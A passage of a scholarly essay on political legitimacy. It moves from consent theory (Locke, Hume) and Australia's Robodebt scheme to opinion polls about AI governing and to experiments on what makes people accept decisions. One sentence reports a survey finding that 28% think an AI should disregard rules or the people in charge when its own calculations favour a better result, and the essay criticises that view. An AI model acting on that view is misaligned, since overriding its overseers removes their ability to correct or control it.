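which holds when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. An official who thinks that the Warden has no right to rule, and puts the chance of success at 80%, stays loyal. If the Warden falls ill and she revises the chance to 90%, she defects. Her opinion of his right has not changed at all. Przeworski concluded that interests can stay quite stable throughout a crisis while behaviour changes abruptly.

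Przeworski listed several events that can change expectations in this way, including the approaching death of a founder with no agreed successor, an economic crisis, foreign pressure and even rumours that someone is about to act. Loss of legitimacy can also do this, but only if people make it visible through unrest or mass non-compliance. A long quiet period is therefore compatible with almost any level of belief, and a sudden revolt doesn't show that belief has just collapsed. Belief can still matter. Przeworski thought that moralists pay little attention to risk, so a country with many principled opponents might have more people willing to move first.

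Elected governments also benefit from obedience that has little to do with belief. Drawing on Przeworski, Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains that losers have a self-interested reason to live with the result, because they know the rules will give them another election in a few years and they might win it. The Warden's opponents have no election to wait for. If they are equally quiet, their reasons must be different, and probably include what they would suffer for resisting.

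Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, goes further and argues that social scientists should stop using legitimacy to explain political order, because the word covers very different and often inconsistent accounts of how obedience comes about. He would have them describe the particular mechanisms instead. In the Warden's country, this would mean finding out how much tax revenue depends on employers deducting it from wages, how much on inspectors and how much on a sense of duty. The answers matter for prediction, because sacking the inspectors would have little effect on the revenue deducted from wages but might wipe out the revenue that depends on inspection. One could accept this advice and keep Weber's concept, since a belief that the ruler is entitled to command may be one of the mechanisms. But a defender of the concept would have to show that this belief is at work, and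 could not assume it just because people obey.

### From acquiescence to right

A defender could try to avoid having to read people's minds by treating their conduct itself as agreement. Locke's theory, which bases authority on consent, supports this argument because it allows consent to be tacit as well as express. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he wrote that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels freely on its roads tacitly consents to its government, and must obey its laws while they do so. The shopkeeper has lived under the Warden all her life, so on this account she seems to have consented many times.

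Hume accepted that the people's consent is "the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but he argued that it has almost never existed. Most governments, he said, began in conquest or usurpation, and even in the English Revolution of 1688 a majority of seven hundred men decided for nearly ten million. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million went along willingly, but nobody gave them a choice, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit.

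Hume's best-known argument concerns people who are said to consent to a government by staying in the country. He argued that a poor peasant or artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who would drown the moment he left. It would be absurd to claim that this man freely consents to the master's rule by remaining on board. Some rulers also forbid people to leave. Hume's examples were the emperor Tiberius, under whom it was a crime for a Roman knight to try to flee to the Parthians, and the old Muscovite state, which forbade travel on pain of death.

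Hume also argued that living under a ruler can amount to consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice. Most people born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth. They obey a prince because they believe he already has a title, and do not think their obedience gives him one. So the more successfully the Warden's defender shows that people believe in the Warden's hereditary right, the weaker his case that they have consented, because people who believe they were born owing obedience do not think they have a choice.

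Hume's example of a usurper shows that the argument from residence would also legitimize a ruler whose subjects reject him. The usurper banishes the lawful royal family and rules for ten or twelve years with such disciplined troops that nobody rebels or even murmurs against him, though his subjects detest what he did. If staying and obeying counted as consent, they would have consented to his rule. When the old prince returns with a foreign army, they welcome him with joy and go on living in the country as before. Residence would give both men the same right to rule, so it can't explain why either has a better title than the other.

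These examples suggest three conditions under which conduct could count as binding consent. People must know that their conduct will count as agreement, and what they are agreeing to. They must be free to refuse without being punished. They must also have a way out that a person of ordinary means could take. Hume thought that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws comes closest to giving true tacit consent. A foreign engineer who moves to the Warden's country for a better salary might meet all three conditions. The shopkeeper, who was born there and has her savings in a shop, probably meets none.

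Tacit consent has a better defence than the one Hume attacked. Silence does sometimes bind people. Simmons, who doubts that many citizens have consented to their states, gave the example of a chairman who proposes moving a meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed to the new time. A patient who will die without an operation can also validly agree to it, even though refusing would be as fatal as jumping off Hume's ship. So a defender can say that hard circumstances alone do not void the shopkeeper's consent. If a country had open borders and taught all its citizens when they reached adulthood that staying meant accepting the laws, continued residence might well carry some weight as consent. Socrates seems to have thought so. Hume noted that in Plato's *Crito* Socrates refuses to escape from prison because he has tacitly promised to obey the laws of Athens.

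This reply is right about what consent can survive, but in its examples people are asked and can refuse, which is not true in the Warden's country. The chairman asks the members, who can object at no cost. The surgeon asks the patient, and may not operate if she refuses. Nobody has asked the shopkeeper, and the Warden would tax her whatever she answered. If he did ask, and let those who refused keep their homes and live outside his authority, the silence of the rest would be far better evidence of consent. Few rulers of any kind have offered this, so the objection is at least as awkward for elected governments that rely on tacit consent. Their defenders usually have other arguments, including the equal say view.

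Hume still thought that people owe allegiance, because society could not survive without magistrates whom people obey, and that a promise adds nothing to this reason. He even gave considerable weight to present possession of power, since changes of government bring so much disorder. A defender of the Warden could adopt this position and drop consent, arguing from the value of order much as Greene's defenders might. People's obedience would then help to show that the Warden can keep order, but it would no longer be the source of his right to rule.

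### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The same two inferences can go wrong when people comply with a computer. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated rule to reclaim welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid. Australians called the scheme Robodebt, although the rule was simple arithmetic, not modern AI. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If the employer's total did not match the income the recipient had reported, and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as actual earnings.

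A student might earn A$13,000 in six months of work and claim benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing. If her employer had recorded her as employed all year, the system would assign her A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. She would appear to have hidden income in the months when she had truthfully reported none, and would receive a demand to repay benefits she had been entitled to.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. Under the settlement, the government paid A$112 million on top of refunding the money and cancelling the remaining debts. Before the courts intervened, an official might have noted that nearly nine in ten of these people had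 paid something and concluded that the public accepted the system's decisions.

People's reasons for paying make that conclusion untenable. Some did not really obey at all, because the government took the money from their continuing benefits or tax refunds. Others faced private debt collectors or a 10% penalty. In December 2016 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, warned on television that people with welfare debts could end up in prison. Recipients had to disprove the system's figure, often with payslips from several years earlier that they no longer had. Many were short of money and could not spend months on a dispute. These motives are all on Weber's list, and most of them would have led people to pay even if they were certain that the figure was wrong.

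Some people probably paid because they trusted the department to have calculated the sum correctly. This is closer to what Weber called legal authority, but the rules that give officials such authority also limit it, and here they gave no power to raise debts in this way. Australian social security law required evidence of what a person had earned in each fortnight, which an average could not provide. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had pointed out the problem before the scheme began, and called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". People who trusted the demand were therefore mistaken about its legal basis, which is what would have made it binding, and their mistake came from the department's letters.

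The best argument from consent is that recipients had agreed to repay overpayments when they applied for benefits. This holds for genuine overpayments, but not for invented ones or for a method that the early letters did not properly explain. Recipients also couldn't escape the demands by giving up their benefits, since the demands concerned money they had already received. The scheme therefore fails all three conditions for binding consent, even for people who paid promptly and never complained. A related argument, that daily use makes automated systems seem legitimate, concerns how an office is conferred.

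People did protest. From the turn of 2017, volunteers in the #NotMyDebt campaign collected accounts from recipients, and a Senate committee held an inquiry that year. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its method, and other recipients could not learn of them because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Like the usurper's subjects in Hume's essay, each recipient had to judge the odds alone. The scheme was finally stopped by a case that Deanna Amato brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid after the government took her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, and it stopped raising debts from averaged income alone.

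## Opinion surveys on unelected rulers and on AI

A taxpayer who believes in the Warden and one who only fears him may behave the same way. A pollster can ask them what they think, but how much their answers reveal depends on the question. Most poll questions about unelected rulers, and all the main ones about AI, concern something other than a right to rule.

### Five kinds of question

Suppose a pollster calls on the shopkeeper. She might ask:

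- How satisfied are you with the Warden's government?
- Do you trust the Warden to act in your interests?
- Would you rather have the Warden or an elected president?
- If you disagreed with one of the Warden's laws, would you still have a duty to obey it?
- Is the Warden entitled to make laws for this country?

These questions cover satisfaction, trust, preference, a sense of duty to obey, and belief in a ruler's right to rule, and the shopkeeper could answer them in almost any combination. She might be dissatisfied because of her tax bill and distrust the Warden because of the oil, yet prefer him to an elected president because she expects an election to end in fighting. She might also think people should obey the law whoever makes it, but deny that the Warden has the right to make it.

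Only the last question directly measures belief in legitimacy. The question about duty comes close, but people can feel bound to obey for the sake of their neighbours without thinking that the ruler has any special standing. The other three measure acceptance in the loose sense. Betancourt and Ponce quote the sociologist Mattei Dogan's complaint that polls on a state's legitimacy often measure "things related to legitimacy without measuring legitimacy directly". They measure political acceptance instead, without asking people for their reasons, which gives a cleaner measure of something other than legitimacy.

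### Two research instruments

The political scientist Bruce Gilley built one of the best-known indexes of state legitimacy. In *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, Gilley (2006) scored 72 states that together held 83% of the world's population. He counts a state as more legitimate the more its citizens treat it as "rightfully holding and exercising political power", a definition close to Weber's. He takes his three components (legality, justification and consent) from Beetham's three tests.

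Gilley's indicators are further from the definition. They include confidence in the police and the civil service, satisfaction with how democracy is working, election turnout and payment of taxes. A citizen can have confidence in the police because they catch burglars, without thinking the government has rightful authority. Using tax payment as an indicator again raises the difficulties of inferring belief from obedience. According to GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, he began with a wider range of indicators but could not get comparable data for enough countries.

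Combining the components hides information too. *State Legitimacy* (2012), an update of the dataset for 52 countries, restates Gilley's argument that justification should count about twice as much as legality or consent. With each component on a scale from 0 to 10, that gives

score = (legality + 2 × justification + consent) ÷ 4

In one hypothetical country, people pay their taxes and think officials obey the law, but few think the system is justified, so it scores 8, 4 and 8 on the three components. In another, people believe in the system but often refuse to cooperate and think its officials are lawless, so it scores 4, 8 and 4. Both have an overall score of 6, so someone who cites that score to defend an unelected ruler can't say whether it reflects belief in his right to rule or something else.

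Arif and Dutta define legitimacy more loosely, as a state's use of power in ways acceptable to its citizens, which is a weaker standard than being entitled to that power. In data from 66 countries, they find that countries with higher legitimacy scores also have better governance, and they argue that legitimacy improves governance. But the data are cross-sectional, so the result would look much the same if good governance made citizens more accepting.

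Levi, Sacks and Tyler's *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (2009) centers on the felt duty to obey. In their model, people who find their government trustworthy and its procedures fair come to feel that they ought to obey it, which leads them to comply. They call the feeling "value-based legitimacy" and the compliance "behavioral legitimacy". Separating the two lets researchers check whether the people who feel the duty are also the people who comply, instead of treating compliance as proof of belief.

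They tested the model on African survey data. In related work, Levi and Sacks's *Legitimating Beliefs* (2007) used people's sense of obligation to the tax authorities as its indicator. The data came from the Afrobarometer, a programme of surveys across the continent, which includes a question on whether the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes. This question is much closer to Weber's belief than one about satisfaction, but it concerns an office, not whoever controls it. The shopkeeper could agree that the tax department has this right and still think the Warden stole the government the department answers to.

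After reviewing research on state-building, Levi (2019) argued that her two earlier conditions, good services and fair procedures, do not fully explain why people in some places believe in their government's legitimacy and people in others do not. People also need a justification of government that they accept. A survey about how well the Warden governs therefore misses part of why people think he has the right to govern. It would be better to ask them why they think so.

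Respondents can also understand the same word differently. Kruse, Ravlik and Welzel (2017) found that people in many countries rate their regimes as much more democratic than they are. They attribute this to low expectations of what a democracy should provide. They argue that mass support for "democracy" indicates that people see democratic rule as legitimate where expectations are high, but can indicate that they see authoritarian rule as legitimate where expectations are low.

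### Daniel Bell and Chinese opinion

*The China Model* (2015), by Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught for many years in China, makes the fullest philosophical use of opinion data to defend unelected rulers. Bell defends a system with elections in the villages, experiments at intermediate levels, and national leaders whom the ruling party selects for ability and virtue, using examinations and their records in lower office. He calls this system vertical democratic meritocracy and presents it as an ideal that China only partly lives up to.

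Bell considers the objection that people outside the ruling group will not regard such a system as legitimate. He replies that the Chinese government has a high degree of legitimacy, meaning that its people see it as morally justified. He attributes this to nationalism, the government's performance and the way it selects its leaders. He draws on surveys of political support and on work by the political scientists Tianjian Shi and Jie Lu, who found that many Chinese people favour a "guardianship" idea of good government, which gives most weight to having capable leaders who look after the people's interests. Shi and Lu contrast it with a liberal idea that stresses procedures for choosing leaders and taking part in politics.

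The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. The standards for judging a political system should come largely from the values of the people who live under it.
2. Surveys show that most Chinese people think their government justified and care more about the quality of leaders than about electing them.
3. So the absence of national elections does not by itself make China's system illegitimate.

Bell's argument is better than the ones the Warden's defenders usually make, because its conclusion is modest and he begins by explaining why opinion should matter. Of the three roles distinguished earlier (sign, condition and cause), he treats acceptance mainly as a condition. A political system has to suit the values of its people, and he uses the surveys to show that this one does. He also treats acceptance as a cause, since a government that people think justified needs less coercion to survive.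 He does not need it as a sign that the leaders are capable, because he argues for that separately, from how the party selects them and from what voters know.

*Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), by Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel of Harvard's Ash Center, appeared five years after his book and contains the longest independent series of Chinese opinion data. It reports on eight waves of face-to-face interviews between 2003 and 2016, with more than 31,000 people in all. The share satisfied with the central government rose from 86.1% to 93.1%, and the share satisfied with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 43.6% to 70.2%.

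People deal with township officials in person, but know the central government largely through the media, which the party controls. So they were least satisfied with the officials they were best placed to judge. Propaganda may have raised satisfaction with the central government. Townships may also have scored lower because they got the unpleasant jobs, such as collecting fees and taking land. The rise of almost 27 points in satisfaction with townships is harder to attribute to propaganda and probably reflects real improvements in people's lives, as the Ash Center researchers also thought.

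None of these questions is about whether the party has a right to rule, so the series supports Bell less than its size suggests. The guardianship findings are more relevant because they concern how people think a government should be constituted. But people who choose good leaders over good procedures when a survey makes them choose may still want both.

People may also hide their opinions. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. They found that between 50% and 70% of respondents supported the party, compared with more than 90% when people were asked directly. Even sincere answers would not settle whether the party has a right to rule.

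One objection to Bell's first step is that the party helped to form the values by which he judges it. The party controls schoolbooks and the press, so Rossi's filter would discard much of its support. Bell could answer that the preference for wise and caring rulers comes from Confucian thought, which predates the party by more than two thousand years. But this defends only the general preference, not the belief that these particular leaders are wise and caring, which depends on what the press is allowed to report about them.

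The other difficulty is dissenters. If about 7% of adults were dissatisfied in 2016, that was more than 70 million people, and any condition that must hold for each person ruled fails for them. Bell could reply that fitting a society's values only requires broad agreement, and that no elected government satisfies everyone either. But supporters of elections can at least say that the losers had an equal vote. Since Chinese dissenters did not, Bell needs some other reason why the majority's values should bind them.

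Towards the end of the book, Bell suggested that the party could seek the people's explicit consent through a referendum on the system, which suggests he did not think polls were enough to establish consent. A referendum would be much better evidence than a satisfaction survey because people would know what effect their answers would have. It would also need open debate beforehand and a real chance that the party could lose.

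### Polls about AI in government

Pollsters have more recently asked about handing political decisions to AI systems. The most widely reported figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which was in the news by February 2026. According to the index, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) covered American voters under 40. In Russia, Gazeta.Ru reported a survey by the job site SuperJob in which 55% favoured replacing officials with AI. Two other American polls, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and a survey by YouGov (2026), found much less enthusiasm.

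| Poll | Who was asked, and when | Who ran or paid for it | What respondents were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, index | Over 6,000 people in 70 countries, seven rounds, 2025 | Non-profit; funders include Google.org and the Future of Life Institute | Whether AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives | 37% agree |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries, online | As above | How they would most like community decisions handled | 3.7% by an AI on their behalf; 49.7% by themselves with an AI's help |
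| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39, 31 October–2 November 2025 | Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank | Giving an advanced AI control of most public policy | 41% support, 49% oppose |
| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov, a polling company | How AI compares with professionals at writing legislation | 12% better, 47% worse |
| Gazeta.Ru on SuperJob | Economically active Russians, May 2026; no sample size published in the report | SuperJob | Algorithms doing the work of officials | 55% in favour, 45% against |
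| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, 5 July–1 August 2026 | University research project | AI making the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | Fewer than 10% would allow it |

Bischof's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reported a survey that IE University in Spain carried out in January 2019, before today's chatbots, among 2,500 adults in seven European countries. A quarter preferred AI to politicians for decisions about governing their country. The director of the centre that ran the survey said that the result challenged "the very notion of popular sovereignty". But people can prefer AI to politicians and still think that the people have a right to choose who decides.

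### Where the 58% comes from

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes a survey round of 1,052 people in which 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The 58% figure doesn't come from a question that asked people to choose between the two. The share who trusted a chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted a chatbot, to 58%, if no one trusted both. Participants who trusted both might still have trusted one more than the other.

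The project's publications report different numbers. The index reports that 55% of people trust chatbots, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which pools three rounds, gives 50%. The same organization's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 58% think AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. The index gives 37% on what looks like the same question, so someone probably attached the trust figure to the wrong question.

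Even the correct figure is weak evidence about government, because chatbots answer questions patiently at any hour and don't make unpopular decisions such as raising taxes. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* called the comparison "a bit of an apples-to-oranges comparison" for similar reasons. The project's index also ranks family doctors above chatbots, but few people would conclude that doctors should run the country.

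### Why the results differ so much

Dislike of politicians explains some of the support for AI. Pew Research Center's *Views of elected officials* (2025) found that people in 25 countries generally rated their elected officials fairly negatively. In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth round, 45.8% said their opinion mattered "a little" or "not at all" in the place where it mattered most to them. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute gave a similar explanation for the Rasmussen result, saying that young people were so disillusioned with traditional institutions that they would hand control to AI.

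The Rasmussen data do not fit that explanation very well. Among respondents who strongly approved of President Trump, 57% supported giving an AI control of most policy, compared with 24% of those who strongly disapproved of him. People can approve of a president and despise Congress, so this doesn't refute Kendal, but he would have to explain why the voters who most strongly disapproved of the president were the least willing to replace politicians with an AI.

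Wording probably matters more. The Rasmussen question followed a statement that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians, and it began "If AI continues to improve". Respondents were given a reason for the change and none against it, and they had to assume that the technology would get better. In SuperJob's survey, 54% supported replacing some members of parliament with algorithms, but the question was likewise worded as if the algorithms would analyse data on voters to defend citizens' interests.

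Two questions about the military show how much wording can affect support for AI. Rasmussen asked about putting an AI in command of the world's largest armed forces to reduce deaths in war, and 35% were in favour. YouGov asked whom people trusted more with decisions about deadly force, and 3% chose the military's AI systems over its leaders, while another 16% trusted both equally. The surveys also differed in other ways, including the age of the respondents, but much of the gap must come from the wording, since Rasmussen's question promised fewer deaths and YouGov's only asked people to compare AI with military leaders.

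People do not always accept AI decisions, even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. On that assumption, 70.6% of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth survey round said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The project warns that its sample is not nationally representative. Participants were online and mostly urban, and 67% were under 35. Such a group might be expected to be friendlier to AI than most, which makes the refusals more striking.

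People also distinguish between an AI that assists and one that decides. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Fewer than one in ten would let it make either decision without human supervision, and 45% to 54% wanted no AI at all in the decisions listed. In the ninth-round figures, thirteen times as many people chose an AI that helps them decide as chose one that decides for them.

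Reports often blur the distinction between AI that assists with decisions and AI that makes them. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* cited the finding that almost half of respondents preferred AI-assisted support for community decisions, then asked in alarm whether people would let an AI agent set tax policy. Only 3.7% of respondents had chosen anything like that, and only 8.4% chose human delegates to decide on their behalf. Most seem to have rejected having anyone else, human or AI, decide for them.

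Attitudes also vary with age, but not in the same direction in every survey. In the Rasmussen survey, 48% of voters aged 18 to 24 supported AI control of policy, against 27% of those aged 35 to 39. YouGov found that 38% of adults under 30 had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. A poll that excludes people over 40 will therefore find more support than a poll of all American adults. SuperJob found the reverse pattern, with 63% of respondents aged 45 or over in favour of replacing officials, compared with 50% of those under 35.

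Trust in AI may also reflect politics more than the systems themselves. Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, while Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. It's hard to think of a change in the technology that would move the two parties in opposite directions.

### Whether any poll asks about a right or a duty

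These polls measure trust, perceived competence, preference, or support for a proposal. None measures whether people think an AI system would be entitled to rule, or whether they would have a duty to obey it. Support for a proposal comes closest to authorisation. But a voter who supports giving an AI control of policy might think it would have the right to govern once lawmakers had handed over their power, or might see it as a risky experiment that he could call off, and the question does not distinguish these views.

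A few survey items come closer to addressing rightful authority. In one of the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 dialogues, 28% agreed that an AI should disregard existing rules, or the people in charge, when its own calculations point to a better result. This view justifies what an AI may do entirely by results. In the ninth round, at least 45% of every demographic group endorsed an opposing explanation, that humans should make the decision because they are the ones affected and the AI is "not affected at all". This reason for denying AI a right to decide would still apply if the AI decided better.

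Some of SuperJob's respondents raised related objections in their comments. One said that nobody could be held to account if something went wrong, and another asked whom the state would send to prison for a fatal mistake. A third thought that new officials with access to the settings would simply replace the old ones. A count of answers for and against doesn't show these objections to how an AI would hold power.

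*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, though the words mean different things. "Trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, even though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about it. "Acceptance" in this literature usually means willingness to use a system, which is different from thinking that the system has the right to command. Biały and colleagues warn that without clearer terms, researchers risk confusing what ought to be the case with what they have found.

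### Questions that would measure belief in an AI's legitimacy

A better survey would name a particular system with a particular power. Imagine that a city council lets an AI system called Assessor decide who lives in its public housing. A pollster could ask the tenants:

1. As far as you know, who decides which flat you live in: Assessor, a housing officer, or someone else?
2. Leaving aside whether its decisions have been good or bad, does Assessor have the right to make them?
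3. Suppose Assessor orders you to move to a smaller flat and you are sure that it has made a mistake. Nobody would check whether you had gone, and no other family is waiting for your flat. Would it be wrong to stay?
4. (For those who answered yes to question 2) What gives Assessor that right: the council's approval, the quality of its decisions, the tenants' agreement, or something else?
5. Suppose Assessor decided just as well but the council had never approved it. Would it still have the right?
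6. If the council overruled Assessor about your flat, whose decision should stand?

The third question is meant to rule out the usual other reasons for obeying. The tenant doesn't agree with the order, has nothing to fear and would harm nobody by staying. If she still thinks it would be wrong to stay, she probably thinks the order itself creates a duty. A question about lying on a form would work less well, because people think lying is wrong whoever asks for the form.

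Tenants who answer yes to both the second and third questions come closest to holding Weber's belief. A tenant who answers yes to the second and no to the third may think that Assessor does nothing wrong in issuing orders, but that its orders don't bind her. The shopkeeper's tax bill illustrated the same difference between being justified in imposing something and having the power to create duties. A tenant who answers no to the second and yes to the third may feel bound to the council or to her neighbours.

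The last three questions show whose authority a tenant believes in. If she says that Assessor would have no right to decide without the council's approval, and that the council should have the last word, she believes in the council's authority and regards Assessor roughly as she would a clerk. If she says that Assessor would keep its right without approval because it decides well, she accepts a claim based on performance, as the 28% apparently did. A pollster should also ask a comparable group of tenants the same questions about a human housing officer. Otherwise a finding that 40% think Assessor entitled to decide would be hard to interpret, because perhaps only 40% think so of anybody in the housing office.

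Surveys should also offer "don't know" as an answer. In YouGov's survey, 25% were unsure how AI compares with professionals at writing legislation, and 28% were unsure whom to trust with deadly force. SuperJob's published percentages on replacing officials add up to 100 with no one undecided. People who have never lived under an automated decision-maker may have no settled view of its rights, and a forced yes or no can make a guess look like a belief. Tenants who have had letters from Assessor for a year are more likely to have a settled view.

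## Experiments on what makes people accept a decision-maker

A poll can show that tenants accept Assessor's decisions without showing why. They may like its accuracy, its polite letters, or the flats it gave them. To find out what causes acceptance, researchers write two or more versions of a description of a decision, randomly assign each respondent to one, and ask everyone the same questions. Biały and colleagues reviewed studies of attitudes to AI and found that 12.4% used survey experiments of this kind, while nearly 60% used ordinary surveys.

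Suppose 600 tenants read that a family must move to a smaller flat. Half, chosen at random, read that a housing officer made the decision, and the other half read that Assessor did. Random assignment should give the two groups a similar mix of ages, tempers and opinions of the council. If the first group rates the decision's legitimacy 4.2 out of 7, the second rates it 3.7, and the gap is too large to put down to luck, then the decider's identity caused it. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. With a standard deviation of 1.25, the gap of 0.5 is 0.4 standard deviations.

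The design suits Weber's question well because it shows what produces a belief. Randomising people can also show whether the belief changes when nothing that could justify it has changed. This bears on the philosophers' question, even though randomising cannot show whether the belief is correct.

### Fair treatment and favourable results

Much of this research goes back to the American psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, whether they felt bound to obey the law, and how the police and courts had treated them. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Whether people saw the authorities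 as legitimate depended more on being treated fairly than on getting the result they wanted. Fair treatment included a chance to state their case, even-handedness and respect.

If Tyler is right, people will accept an unwelcome order from someone they never chose as long as that person hears them out, which would help defenders of unelected rulers. But his interviews were not an experiment. Drivers may remember a traffic stop as fair because they already trusted the police or because they got off with a warning.

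Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 27 experiments in Sweden to test whether the way a decision is made affects people's willingness to accept it. Some used short written accounts of a decision. In one of these, the researchers asked 451 travellers at Gothenburg's central station whether they would want a ban on religious symbols in local schools. The travellers then read that a referendum, the elected council or expert administrators had made the decision, and which way it had gone. In other experiments, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. They randomly assigned each class a way of deciding. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how fair things had been and how willing they were to accept and comply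 with the decision.

Getting the preferred result affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did, even though the comparison favoured procedure. It was between a direct vote of the people, probably the most effective method a government has, and decisions by experts or representatives. Acceptance rarely differed between decisions made by experts and those made by elected representatives.

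A little arithmetic shows how Tyler's finding and this one can both be true. Let *A* be the amount by which a better procedure raises perceived fairness, and *B* the amount by which each unit of perceived fairness raises acceptance. Let *C* be the amount by which a welcome result raises perceived fairness, and *D* the amount by which it raises acceptance directly. Then

effect of procedure = *A* × *B*

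effect of a welcome result = *C* × *B* + *D*

With invented values of *A* = 0.20, *B* = 0.50, *C* = 0.20 and *D* = 0.10, on scales from 0 to 1, procedure adds 0.10 to acceptance and a welcome result adds 0.20. Perceived fairness is strongly linked to acceptance, as Tyler says. But people also rate a procedure as fairer when it has given them what they wanted, as they did in 25 of the 27 experiments. A high fairness rating may therefore partly reflect satisfaction with the result.

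Esaiasson and colleagues ran another experiment on 1,001 adults from a random sample of Swedes, using a live controversy over whether towns could ban begging. Overall, acceptance did not detectably depend on whether a referendum or the council had decided, but it depended heavily on the result. The two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found that people whose side had won thought the decision much more acceptable. Vittori (2024) tested how Italians reacted to decisions on inheritance tax and legalising soft drugs. Respondents liked referendums best and did not prefer experts to parliament.

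These results are limited in what they can overturn. Most research on fair procedures concerns officials dealing with one person, such as an applicant refused a building permit, whereas the Swedish experiments concerned policies that bind everyone. People may care more about courtesy when they apply for a permit than when a tax law is made. Esaiasson and colleagues also accept that fair procedures may build trust over many years, which an experiment where people read a story once could not reveal.

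The Warden's defender might still cite the finding that Swedes accept experts' decisions about as readily as those of elected representatives. But those experts worked for public bodies in a democracy, and respondents may have accepted them because an elected government had put them in charge of schools. The Warden's appointees have no such backing. The experiments also measured acceptance of one decision, not belief in anyone's right to rule.

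### Putting an AI system in the decider's place

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an early experiment on AI and political legitimacy. It uses a distinction common in research on the European Union between input legitimacy (whether citizens have a say), throughput legitimacy (the quality of the process) and output legitimacy (the results).

In April 2019, 572 volunteers from a German online panel read about 250 words on how the EU distributes its annual budget, with a pie chart of the shares. In one version, politicians decided alone, as they do now. In another, an AI system proposed decisions and politicians passed them. In the third, the AI system decided alone. The text presented the two AI versions as hypothetical. Everyone saw the same pie chart, so the budget could not explain any difference in the ratings.

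| What respondents rated | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens could take part and have influence | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Throughput: the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | −0.07 (no clear difference) | −0.35 |
| Output: the process could reach the EU's stated goals | −0.08 (no clear difference) | −0.22 |
| Output: respondents accepted and agreed with the decision | +0.03 (no clear difference) | −0.35 |

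The figures are differences from the version in which politicians decided alone, on five-point scales. They are modest, but the AI system scored lowest on every measure when it decided by itself. When politicians kept the final say, only the input rating clearly fell. (The paper lists the expected advantage of politicians over the mixed arrangement on throughput as confirmed, but its own figures show no clear difference.)

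The input result counts against AI less than it seems to, because the questions asked whether "people like me" could influence the decision, and respondents who read that a computer had set the budget were right to think they could not. Even the politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5 on this measure. The output result is more surprising, because people judged the same budget less likely to achieve the same goals when an AI system had set it alone. This need not be mere prejudice, since few readers can tell from a pie chart whether a budget will help the environment, and it is reasonable for them to consider who drew it up.

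The respondents were unpaid volunteers, 59% of whom had been through higher education, and they answered before chatbots were in common use. The levels they reported may well have changed since, but the study's lesson about method still holds. Starke and Lünich warned that a system that produces good results fairly and openly may still seem illegitimate to people.

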